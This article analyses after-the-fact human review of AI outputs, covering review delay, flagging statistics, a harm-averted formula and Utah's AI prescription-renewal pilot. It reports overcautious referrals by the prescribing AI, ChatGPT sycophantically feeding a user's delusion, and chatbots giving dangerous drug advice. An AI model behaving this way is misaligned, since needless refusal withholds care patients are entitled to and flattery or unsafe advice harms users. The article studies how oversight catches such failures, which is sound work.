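# After-the-fact review of AI outputs: what human reviewers can catch when they see them late

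## What is after-the-fact review of AI outputs?

After-the-fact review of AI outputs is a safety and quality check that a person carries out after the user has received an output and may have acted on it. The output may be a chatbot's answer, a renewed prescription or a post on a social network. Such review is one form of human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when they see a risk that calls for it. Because the monitoring starts late, what a reviewer can still achieve depends on what the user has done in the meantime.

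In an invented but ordinary case, a woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a health chatbot at 9 pm whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot answers that a few days of ibuprofen will do no harm, which is wrong because the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. She takes one tablet at 10 pm and another at 7 am. At 8 am a nurse who works for the service reads the exchange while reviewing the night's conversations. At 8.20 the nurse phones her, tells her to stop and asks about signs of bleeding. The review comes too late to prevent the first two doses, but it can still prevent the others she would have taken that week.

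OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT happen outside normal clinic hours (8 am to 5 pm). Clinic hours cover little more than a third of the day, so steady round-the-clock use would produce roughly the same figure. Still, a review team that keeps office hours will find most of its cases already waiting when it arrives.

### Before, during or after

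In review before release, unlike after-the-fact review, a person must approve an output before the user receives it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on patient actors with Google's medical chatbot, g-AMIE. The chatbot takes the patient's history and drafts a diagnosis and a plan, but the patient gets no individual advice until a physician has edited or authorised the draft.

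Under live supervision, a person watches the exchange as it happens and can interrupt. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) supervised the related system AMIE this way at a primary care practice in Boston. For each of 100 patients, one of seven physicians watched the chat through a shared screen and was instructed to interrupt if, for instance, they saw an immediate danger to someone or a potential for clinical harm, but none of them had to. Right after each chat, the physician also talked to the patient and corrected any errors, which is, strictly speaking, after-the-fact review with a delay of minutes.

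*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts such arrangements by the person's causal role. A person is a "gate" if the process can't produce any output without their contribution, and a "switch" if the process runs by itself but the person can redirect it. The g-AMIE physician is a gate. The AMIE supervisor and the morning nurse are both switches, but only the supervisor can act before the advice takes effect. A review is late if it comes after the user has acted, even if only two minutes after. A batch of decisions can wait three days for a reviewer and still get a timely check if nothing goes out until the reviewer has finished.

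Researchers in this field don't yet agree on terms. Vedadi and colleagues call their arrangement "asynchronous oversight" because the physician doesn't have to be present during the chat. Baum and Laux use "asynchronous" only for periodic review of what a system has already done, which is nearly the opposite.

Whether late review can help the person affected depends on how the harm unfolds. Nobody can unsend the 9 pm answer, but its harm builds with each tablet the person takes, and a phone call can stop them taking more. Baum and Laux also hold that late review aims at the system's future behaviour and not at the decision already made. They are right that the decision can't be changed, but a taxonomy of decisions doesn't account for how the harm unfolds afterwards.

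### Why services let the answer go first

The most obvious reason to review answers after they are sent is speed. The woman wanted an answer at 9 pm. If the service had held the answer for a nurse on the day shift to check, she would have had a safe answer at 8 am, quite possibly after taking the tablet anyway.

After-the-fact review can also save staff time. Live supervision requires a trained person for the whole of every conversation, and Vedadi and colleagues present their design partly as a way to avoid this. Their physicians still had to read every case, but they spent less time on each one than physicians in earlier work had spent on full consultations.

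A general chatbot has too many conversations for people to review them all. OpenAI counts more than 40 million people a day who bring health questions to ChatGPT. If a reviewer needed only one minute per person, an optimistic assumption for illustration, one day's questions would fill about 83,000 eight-hour shifts. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, surveyed 21 purpose-built chatbots and judged manual review of every interaction "unlikely to scale". They prefer to have software pick out risky conversations for people to read. They also found that most of the studies reported no human monitoring during use, so the realistic alternative to late review is often no review.

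Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) argue in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* that retrospective manual review neither scales nor prevents harm in real time, and they propose automatic checks that run before a message reaches anyone. This is a good argument against relying on late review alone, but a weaker one for dropping late review, because their own results show that automatic checks also miss many errors.

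Services already combine review before and after release. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a Utah pilot of AI prescribing in which physicians review the first 250 renewal requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. Clinicians or moderators read some therapy chatbots' conversations to look for bad advice and signs of danger. In hospitals, alerts prompt staff to recheck patients whose results or treatment seem wrong, and second readers review scans already used to guide care. Social media platforms publish most posts at once and have moderators judge the doubtful ones later. Companies behind general chatbots have people read conversations that software has flagged. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a small team that does this and can ban accounts.

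### Where the hours go

The review delay is the time from the moment an output reaches its user to the moment a reviewer acts on it. For the woman with the sore back, it was 11 hours and 20 minutes. The process has six stages: the service sends the output, a random draw selects it or software or a user flags it as possibly harmful, it waits in a queue, a reviewer reads it, the reviewer judges it, and someone acts. Suppose software flagged her exchange at 9.01 pm, and the nurse needed ten minutes to read and judge it and another ten to reach her by phone. The queue then accounts for 10 hours and 59 minutes of the delay. Having a nurse on the night shift would remove most of that wait, while working twice as fast would save only ten minutes.

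Problems with later review can begin when an output is sent, if the service doesn't record who received it. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent a semester reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The logs were anonymous for good privacy reasons, so a tutor who found a wrong explanation couldn't tell which student to correct.

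The danger at the selection stage is that an output nobody flags or samples is never reviewed. OpenAI has acknowledged that its automatic blocking sometimes let through content it should have stopped, usually because the classifier, the software that rates messages for risk, underestimated how serious the content was. Flagging that relies on a similar classifier will have the same weakness.

Real cases and false alarms both lengthen queues, which also grow overnight and at weekends. A service can shorten them if it pays for the staff. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which software screened every conversation as it happened and alerted the study's clinicians, who read each flagged transcript within two hours and decided whether to phone the user. An alert is a request for a particular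 person to look at a flagged case and act. Two hours is fast for this kind of work, but the woman waited only one hour before she took her first tablet.

Someone then has to read the transcripts attentively. The tutors' main complaint was that the work was repetitive, so a reviewer may struggle to pay attention by the hundredth transcript of the day. Judging a transcript is even harder when it lacks the deciding fact. If the woman had never mentioned warfarin, the chatbot's answer would have looked reasonable to the nurse as well.

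The last stage is action, and a reviewer who gets everything else right can still fail here. Gaube and colleagues point out that intervening takes both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to do something about it. They warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without power, which creates an illusion of control. A nurse who has no number to call, or no authority to change a prescription, can notice an error but not correct it unless there is a route of escalation, meaning a way to pass the case to someone who has that power.

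### Three purposes

People who set up late review may have different purposes. One is to help the person affected. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports that staff in a trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies such as medical advice. To help users this way, reviewers need to act quickly and have the user's name and a way to reach them.

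Another is to measure how often the system errs. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support agent at the company T-Tech. Professional assessors read 722 segments of its live conversations and found critical errors in 0.7% of them (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.6%), against a company limit of 5%. In another review of the same agent, assessors looked for consultation errors in general and found at least one in 9.3% of interactions. The second rate is about thirteen times the first, so readers need to know what counted as an error to interpret an error rate. Speed hardly matters for measurement, because a reviewer who reads the conversations a month late will get the same percentage, although the company may be running a different version by then. The outputs do need to be a random sample, drawn by chance with a known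 probability for each output, because a set of complaints will make any system look worse than it is.

The remaining purpose is to correct the system for later users. Stoianov and colleagues had assessors read 674 of the agent's answers, turned the recurring faults into 14 yes-or-no checks and built ten of these into training as penalties. In an offline test, the share of text answers with unsupported, distorted or rule-breaking statements fell from 12.3% to 8.1%. The tutors had the same aim, but their lecturer wanted to establish the quality of their feedback first and let it change the assistant only once during the study. The tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference, and redesigning their screens did not resolve this. Faas and colleagues conclude that the cause was the lack of a connection between the reviewers and the system's behaviour.

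Reviewers have to divide their working hours among these tasks. A nurse who reads only the most alarming conversations will help more patients per shift than one who reads a random sample, but will learn much less about how often the chatbot is wrong.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Four terms describe how well a flag works. The table illustrates them with invented numbers. In this example, software has screened 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are actually harmful.

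| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are harmful, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that are flagged, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that are not flagged, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, here 16 of 65, or about 25%, so about three out of four cases in a reviewer's queue will be false alarms.

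Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If harmful outputs become ten times rarer, at 0.2%, the same software's positive predictive value drops to about 3%, or about 31 false alarms for every real case, even though it distinguishes harmful outputs from harmless ones as well as before.

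Chen and colleagues' results show the same effect when errors are common. They tested software that looks for errors in AI-drafted replies to patients at Stanford, using a physician's reading of 100 drafts as the standard. The physician found errors in 57 drafts, and the better of two versions of the software found them in 36. When that version had to name the broad type of error, its sensitivity was 64% and its specificity was 92.5%. Both are lower than in the table, but its positive predictive value was still close to 60% because 73 of the 500 possible combinations of draft and error type were real errors. Errors were this common partly because the researchers had deliberately over-represented drafts that the software had flagged.

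In the wellness chatbot pilot, by contrast, 10 of the 125 participants set off an alert, and clinicians judged that none of them needed a phone call. The designers had tuned the flag for high sensitivity, and they had excluded anyone with recent suicidal thoughts, so real emergencies were bound to be rare. Ten alerts is also a small sample. A flag with a true positive predictive value of 25% would still produce ten false alarms in a row about one time in eighteen. The alerts can't be used to estimate sensitivity either, because they don't include any dangers the software missed.

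Reviewers have the same blind spot for the four missed cases in the table. After reading all 65 flagged outputs, they will know the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity. To estimate sensitivity, someone has to read some of the 935 unflagged outputs, and a random sample of 100 would contain none of the four harmful ones nearly two times out of three.

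## Which harms can a late reviewer still stop or repair?

A late reviewer's chances of helping the user depend on how fast the harm occurs and whether anyone can reverse it. Those chances also depend on whether the harm shows in one output or only across many, because reviewers can't act on a problem they can't see in what they read.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts catastrophic risks by speed and reversibility in much the same way. OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that its harm is "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or no feasible remedy exists. OpenAI was considering harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, but the same reasoning applies to a single patient. A service can leave a slow, repairable harm to late review much more safely than a fast or permanent one.

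### Speed, reversibility and visibility

| Example | How fast the harm occurs | Can anyone reverse it? | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous overdose advice | Minutes to hours | Sometimes, for a few hours | One output |
| Wrong 90-day blood pressure prescription | Days to weeks | Mostly | One output, read with the patient's record |
| Leaked cloud key | Minutes | The leak no, the access yes | One output |
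| Delusion fed over weeks | Weeks | Partly | The whole conversation |
| Triage system that underrates one group | Hours for a patient, months for the group | Rarely for patients it has already failed | Many patients' outcomes |

Suppose a chatbot tells someone with toothache that an overdose of paracetamol (acetaminophen) is safe. The antidote, N-acetylcysteine, works best when given early. According to *Educational Case*, a teaching article on this kind of poisoning, only 6–7% of patients develop liver injury or failure if treated within 8 to 10 hours, and the antidote still does some good after that. *N-Acetylcysteine for Preventing Acetaminophen-Induced Liver Injury*, a review of 34 studies with 19,580 patients, found it effective at preventing death if treatment began within 8 hours and no later than 24. A reviewer who reads the advice six hours after the overdose can still prevent most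 of the damage by sending the person to hospital.

Other overdoses leave much less time. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, had been drinking and had taken a high dose of the herbal drug kratom when he asked ChatGPT in the early hours of 31 May 2025 whether the sedative Xanax would help his nausea. The chatbot called the mix risky but never told him it could be deadly, according to his parents' lawsuit, which Futurism describes. Nelson died of an overdose the same day. OpenAI denies wrongdoing, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI faces grim lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role in teen overdose*. A reviewer would have had hours at most to respond to that last answer, and one who started work that morning might well have been too late. But Nelson had been asking the chatbot about drugs for 18 months, according to Virdi's *ChatGPT's Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen's Overdose*, so a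 reviewer would have had more than a year to respond to his earliest questions. His mother told reporters that his conversation was never flagged, according to Deseret News (2026).

A wrong prescription usually leaves a reviewer more time to act. In a hypothetical case, an AI service renews a patient's blood pressure tablets for 90 days at twice the intended dose. If the patient takes one tablet a day and a reviewer phones after 12 hours, the reviewer can prevent about 89 of the 90 wrong doses. *Adverse drug reactions and correlations with drug–drug interactions* gives some idea of what happens when the call comes later. Staff had withdrawn the suspected drug in 94% of its 1,803 reports of reactions to drugs of all kinds, and 81% of the reactions had improved and another 13% had resolved. These figures probably overstate the benefit of withdrawal, because many of the patients also received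 treatment and the reports leave out reactions that nobody noticed. Lowering the dose also can't reverse an injury from a fall the patient had while dizzy.

Suppose next that an AI coding assistant publishes a company's cloud key, a password that lets software use its servers, on the code-sharing site GitHub. When a writer at the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security group, posted such keys there as bait, strangers were testing them within minutes. In a similar experiment, Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* recorded the vast majority of attacks within an hour. The owner can't take back the posting, but can deactivate the key to stop further use and issue a new one. This remedy doesn't work for secrets that can't be replaced, such as someone's diagnosis.

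Delusions develop much more slowly. In 2025 ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world rested on him. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Brooks took about three weeks to break free and that the conversation ran to 300 hours and over a million words. A reviewer who saw one message at a time could mistake much of this for ordinary flattery. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Their labelling software found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages, so a reviewer who read one user message at random would see no sign of it about five times in six. *DelusionEval*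 (2026) replayed conversations from 18 such users to current chatbots and found that the chatbots still behave in ways typical of these spirals.

The triage system's unequal error rates are even harder to catch. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system sorts patients' messages by urgency and wrongly marks 10% of urgent cases as routine in one group of patients and 20% in another. A reviewer who sees 20 urgent cases from each group would find, on average, two mistakes in the first and four in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 500 from each group, the averages would be 50 and 100, a difference too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. The reviewer also has to find out which cases really were urgent, which may take weeks.

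Some harms that show only across many outputs affect each person separately, while others come from accumulation, and the two need different remedies. Each patient whom the triage system underrates is harmed, even if nobody notices the pattern. Howard and Kira (2026), in *Remove or Reduce*, distinguish posts that are dangerous in small doses, such as instructions for suicide, from posts that become harmful only in large doses, such as pictures of very thin models. They call this a hypothesis that still needs empirical testing. If they are right, a reviewer can prevent the harm from large doses by reducing how much of the material a person sees, without catching every item. Reducing the number of triage mistakes wouldn't be enough, because each remaining mistake would still hurt someone.

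### A formula for the harm averted

A simple model combines the speed of the harm with the quality of the review:

Share of harm averted = share of outputs reviewed × reviewer sensitivity × effect of the intervention × 2^(−d/h)

Here d is the review delay and h is the harm half-life, the time it takes for half of an output's total harm to occur.

If reviewers read a random 5% of outputs, they see about 5% of the harmful ones, so the first factor is about 5%. Reading flagged outputs instead changes this figure. In the earlier table of 1,000 outputs, the software flagged only 6.5%, but these included 80% of the harmful ones, so the first factor would be 80%.

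Reviewer sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that reviewers recognise among those they read, and it can be well below 100% even for experts. When three members of Moore and colleagues' team independently labelled the same messages, with three earlier messages for context, their agreement was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

The effect of the intervention is the share of the remaining harm that the reviewer's action prevents. If half of the patients answer the phone and follow the advice, and the rest carry on as before, the effect is 50%. It can also be zero. After Brooks had seen through the delusion, he wrote to OpenAI's support team to report severe psychological harm and warn that others might be at risk. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that the first personal reply explained how to change the name that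 ChatGPT called him, so sending it sooner would not have made it useful.

The last factor is the share of the harm still to come when the reviewer acts. If that share has a half-life of h hours, it halves d/h times during a delay of d hours. With a half-life of 2 hours, a 12-hour delay halves it six times, leaving 1/64, or about 1.6%. With a half-life of 30 days (720 hours), the same delay is only a sixtieth of a half-life, and about 99% remains.

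| Share of harm averted after a 12-hour delay | Half-life 2 hours | Half-life 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every output read, no mistakes, fully effective action | 1.6% | 98.9% |
| 5% of outputs read, no mistakes, fully effective action | 0.08% | 4.9% |
| 5% read, 80% sensitivity, 50% effect | 0.03% | 2.0% |

Reading only 5% of outputs divides both results by twenty. For the slow harm, sampling accounts for nearly all of the loss in the second row, and a reviewer who acted instantly would raise the 4.9% only to 5%. For the fast harm, most of the loss comes from the delay. Cutting the delay from 12 hours to about 3 hours 20 minutes would achieve as much as reading all the outputs instead of 5%. A service with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on shortening the delay when harms are fast and on reading more outputs when they are slow. The right sample size also depends on what the service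 wants to learn.

The half-life is the hardest number to get. Records sometimes help. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) found that 90% of the engagement with Facebook posts comes within 30 hours, which implies a half-life of about nine hours if the decline is steady and exponential. Nobody keeps such records for most AI advice, and a guess based on symptoms can be badly wrong. Liver injury from paracetamol typically starts 24 to 72 hours after the overdose, according to *ALiEM Blog and Podcast Watch*, a digest of teaching material for emergency doctors. A half-life based on that timetable would suggest the reviewer had days, but the antidote works best within about eight hours. The half-life should therefore be based on when harm becomes unavoidable, which may be long before it becomes visible.

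### Where the formula fails

The formula doesn't fit a single irreversible act, because it assumes that harm builds up gradually. If a user acts one hour after reading an answer and all of the harm occurs at that moment, the half-life is one hour. A perfect reviewer would then prevent all of the harm by stepping in after 30 minutes and none of it after two hours, whereas the formula gives 71% and 25%. The formula can still be right as an average over many users who act at different times. In that case, the 1.6% in the table means that about one user in 64 hasn't acted yet, and the reviewer can protect that user completely but can't protect the other 63.

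Irreversible actions matter more as AI agents start to do things themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents and classed about 0.8% of them, or roughly 8,000, as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's model Claude classified each action separately, so the count would miss a series of reversible steps that together caused lasting damage.

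The formula also fails when harm spreads from person to person. If a user reposts a chatbot's false health claim, calling that user won't reach the people who have already read it and passed it on. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, modelled this kind of spread on Twitter. For posts under a hashtag that dismissed climate change as a scam, they put the typical half-life at 7.48 minutes. For removal after 24 hours, 2^(−d/h) is practically zero, but in their model removal at that point still averts 29% of the harm.

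Part of the reason is that attention to a post fades quickly at first and then very slowly. By their equations, about 14% of the direct reactions are still to come after a day. The rest of the gain comes from shortening the chain of reposts. Without removal, each post leads directly to an average of 0.75 further posts, and the whole chain averages four posts. Removing each harmful post after 24 hours cuts the 0.75 to about 0.65 and the chain to about 2.8 posts. This optimistically assumes that the platform finds and removes every harmful descendant on the same schedule. Spread can also make delay more harmful than the formula implies. In the simulations of *Evaluating Moderation in Online Social Network* (2025), late moderation could allow a tipping point at which many exposed users started spreading toxic content at once.

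The formula multiplies averages, which is accurate only if reviewers are as likely to read one kind of harmful output as another. A service that relies on users' complaints doesn't meet this condition, because users don't complain about harm they can't see. The person who took too much paracetamol has only vague symptoms on the first day and no reason to complain. A patient whom the triage system wrongly marked as routine doesn't know that someone else would have been seen sooner. Brooks made his report only after nearly a month, once he realised that the chatbot was feeding his delusion. In cases like these, complaints bring almost none of the harmful outputs to a reviewer while a review could help most, however promptly the service answers the complaints it gets. Random samples and automatic flags at least don't depend on the victim noticing the harm.

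### When lateness helps

Delay can also help a reviewer, because some errors can't be recognised until more is known. Whether the triage system was wrong to send a patient home may depend on what happened the following week, and a hospital may learn only at a follow-up many months later that a scan had shown an early cancer. For the chatbot delusions, the reviewer needs the rest of the conversation, or even the rest of the user's history. Moore and colleagues' logs consisted of 4,761 separate conversations with a median length of 14 messages, so a reviewer who opened just one would often see very little of the pattern.

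In the formula, reviewer sensitivity can rise with delay while the last factor falls. As an invented example, suppose a delusion has a half-life of ten days, and a reviewer would recognise it 10% of the time after one day, 60% after a week and 90% after three weeks. If every conversation gets read and every intervention works, review averts about 9% of the harm after one day, 37% after a week and 21% after three weeks. Of these three times, one week is the best for a single review, even though the reviewer would recognise more delusions after three. Reviewing early and again later would be better still, since a conversation that looked harmless on the first day may not look harmless on the eighth.

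How much hindsight reviewers need is open to dispute. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) had a language model look for signs of unhealthy attachment in 30 dialogues, and it sometimes found them in the user's first message. Another AI model had written those dialogues, though, and real users may show attachment less obviously. Adler makes a similar case from a real conversation. He took a sample of 200 messages from Brooks's chats and ran classifiers on it that OpenAI had helped develop. More than 85% of the chatbot's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Adler told Nolan that the signal existed but was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

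He is probably right that software could have flagged Brooks's conversation well before the third week. But he chose a conversation that he already knew had ended badly, and agreeable chatbots also agree with many people who are well. Without the same test on ordinary conversations, nobody can tell how many of those the software would also have flagged for review.

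## What changes when clinicians check AI advice after the patient has it?

Prescription renewals look well suited to late review because, as in the blood pressure example, a reviewer who catches an error the next morning can still prevent most of the wrong doses. Utah is testing how well late review works for renewals. In January 2026 the state let the company Doctronic renew prescriptions by AI under a plan that relaxes the checks in steps. Physicians first approve every renewal before it goes out, then check every renewal afterwards, and finally only a sample.

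Prescription renewals account for roughly 80% of all medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The law normally reserves renewals for licensed professionals, but Utah has a "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which officials waive particular rules for companies that want to test AI. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how patients use Doctronic's service. They confirm their identity on a website and answer a chatbot's questions about their prescription and medical history, while the system looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. If the AI finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. If the request needs more attention, it transfers the patient to a Doctronic doctor.

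Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all sides signed in October 2025, the patient also photographs the pill bottle or its label. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and laboratory tests. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The list of eligible medicines started with about 190 entries, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and refer it to a Doctronic physician if they have concerns.

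### From approving everything to reading a sample

Published accounts of the plan differ. In Nonalgorithmic's version, physicians approve the first 250 requests in each group of medicines. In the signed agreement, the count is the first 250 patients across all medicines.

| Phase | Patients | When a physician reads the renewal | Share read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Before it goes to the pharmacy | All |
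| Two | Next 1,000 | Afterwards | All |
| Three | Everyone after that | Afterwards, in a monthly review | 5–10% |

Some of the confusion may come from Utah's other pilots. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a similar plan for a company called Legion that starts with the first 250 requests rather than the first 250 patients. One patient may renew several medicines, so 250 patients can produce many more than 250 decisions.

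Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases, but under the agreement, physicians read all of them. The office can amend the plan in writing, so the 10% figure could reflect a change. However, the Utah Department of Commerce's April 2026 letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, still describes phase two as clinician review "soon after the prescription is issued" and mentions sampling only for phase three.

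The letter requires Doctronic to demonstrate consistent safety, as well as reach 250 patients, before phase one can end. The agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often the AI approves a request and how often physicians agree with the AI, but it doesn't set a passing threshold. State officials can therefore wait to see how often physicians disagree with the AI before deciding how much disagreement to accept.

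The plan also does not define "soon" in hours. The difference between one day and one week is modest for most blood pressure tablets, but it could be serious for a patient who has started to bleed and has just received another 90 days of a blood thinner.

In phase two, physicians are to assess the AI's performance: whether the renewal was appropriate, whether the medication history was accurate, and how well the AI screened for interactions, assessed symptoms and reasoned about them. The plan has no matching procedure for the patient whose renewal turns out to be wrong, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page about the pilot, says that Doctronic's doctors will follow up with individual patients as needed. They are in a good position to do so because, unlike the tutors with their anonymous logs, they know who the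 patient is and which pharmacy has the prescription. A quick reviewer might even cancel the prescription after its release but before the patient collects it, and so before any harm.

Phase three protects individual patients much less. Suppose patients renew at an even rate and physicians review each month's 5–10% sample on the last day of the month. The average renewal is then 15 days old. On average, a patient with a wrong 90-day supply has used a sixth of it, and a patient with a wrong 30-day supply has used half. Even if physicians recognised every error and every patient stopped at once, the review would prevent only about 4–8% of the wrong doses from 90-day supplies and 2.5–5% of those from 30-day supplies. Monthly sampling can show the company and the state whether the AI is getting worse, but nearly all patients who have already received a wrong renewal will finish it.

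In every phase, the AI still has to refer complicated cases to a physician before release. Most of the protection in phase three would therefore depend on how well the AI recognises requests it shouldn't handle alone.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, for instance because the patient needed new laboratory tests. Physicians considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious.

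For every 100 requests, this works out roughly as follows.

| | Physician saw a reason to hold the renewal | Physician saw no such reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI referred the case | 19 | 9 | 28 |
| AI recommended renewal | 6 | 66 | 72 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The AI referred 19 of the 25 cases in which a physician saw a reason to hold the renewal. If its referrals count as flags, their sensitivity was about 75% and their positive predictive value was 69%. The six cases it didn't refer matter most for the later phases. In phase one, a physician could ask for the missing test before the prescription went out, but in phase two the pharmacy would already have the prescription. At the same rates, 1,000 requests would include about 65 such cases.

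A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals and usually thought the first hadn't needed the extra information. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97% of the cases where the AI had recommended it. Accepting either physician's approval raises the sensitivity of the referrals to about 90%, but this rule can only move the figure in the AI's favour. The second physician read only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, and would probably have doubted some of the undisputed renewals as well.

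About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic had rated the disagreements on a published risk scale and put all of them between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. These results are stronger evidence for the safety of the AI and its physicians together than for the AI alone, because a physician had to authorise every prescription, and any dangerous renewal that a physician stopped would not have caused an incident.

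The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in the result. There is no sign that they were lenient, and they requested more information in 9% of cases, which suggests they weren't simply approving everything. Still, outsiders have to trust their judgement. According to State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a sensible comparison because physicians do differ over renewals, but it doesn't rule out shared errors. The physicians judged each renewal using the information the AI had gathered, so if that information left out a patient's new stomach ulcer, two physicians and the AI could all agree on the wrong answer.

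Phase one is also small, with only 250 patients planned. An error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals would probably not appear in 250 of them. Doctronic's application to the state cites an earlier, larger company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different skill from noticing that an old prescription no longer suits a patient.

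The system used in phase two may also differ from the one physicians tested in phase one. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medicines in response to the overcautious referrals. That would be reasonable, because patients gain nothing from an unnecessary referral. But there is a trade-off between false alarms and missed cases, so tuning could also cause the AI to refer fewer of the cases that do need a physician. The 91% agreement would then describe an older, more cautious version. The state seems aware of this risk. Its data sheet, which TechTarget quotes, calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says officials aren't rushing to reduce it.

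Seven months after the January launch, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. Perrone had reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. All the published results therefore come from review before release, and none yet show how the retrospective phase works. The slides list both an independent evaluation, which the state has started, and third-party validation of the data Doctronic reports. The original agreement runs for 12 months from October 2025 and allows one extension of up to 12 more, so the pilot needed an extension to continue into the winter of 2026.

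Utah is trying AI on harder decisions before this question has been answered. In October 2026 it added three pilots, one of which involves initial prescriptions for acne treatments (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). A first prescription lacks one of the protections of a renewal, which is that a clinician has already chosen the medicine for the patient.

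### What the physicians object to

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board, which advises the state on licensing physicians, had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In its letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board argued that every refill requires clinical judgement to adjust doses, look for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the medicine still works. Patients who keep refilling without such an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

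The board's chair, the family physician Alan Smith, gave Perrone the example of blood thinners, which are on the list and become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer or another condition that causes internal bleeding. Smith, speaking personally, said he often finds that a patient's history has changed after six months.

A day later, the Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot. It replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the office could change or cancel it at any time. Its main reason was that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision, so the pilot already met the standard of care. That is a good answer for phase one, but the plan later removes this review, and the board was objecting to a system meant to work without it. The department did say that phase two will begin only if phase one proves safe,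 so the remaining dispute is over what would count as proof.

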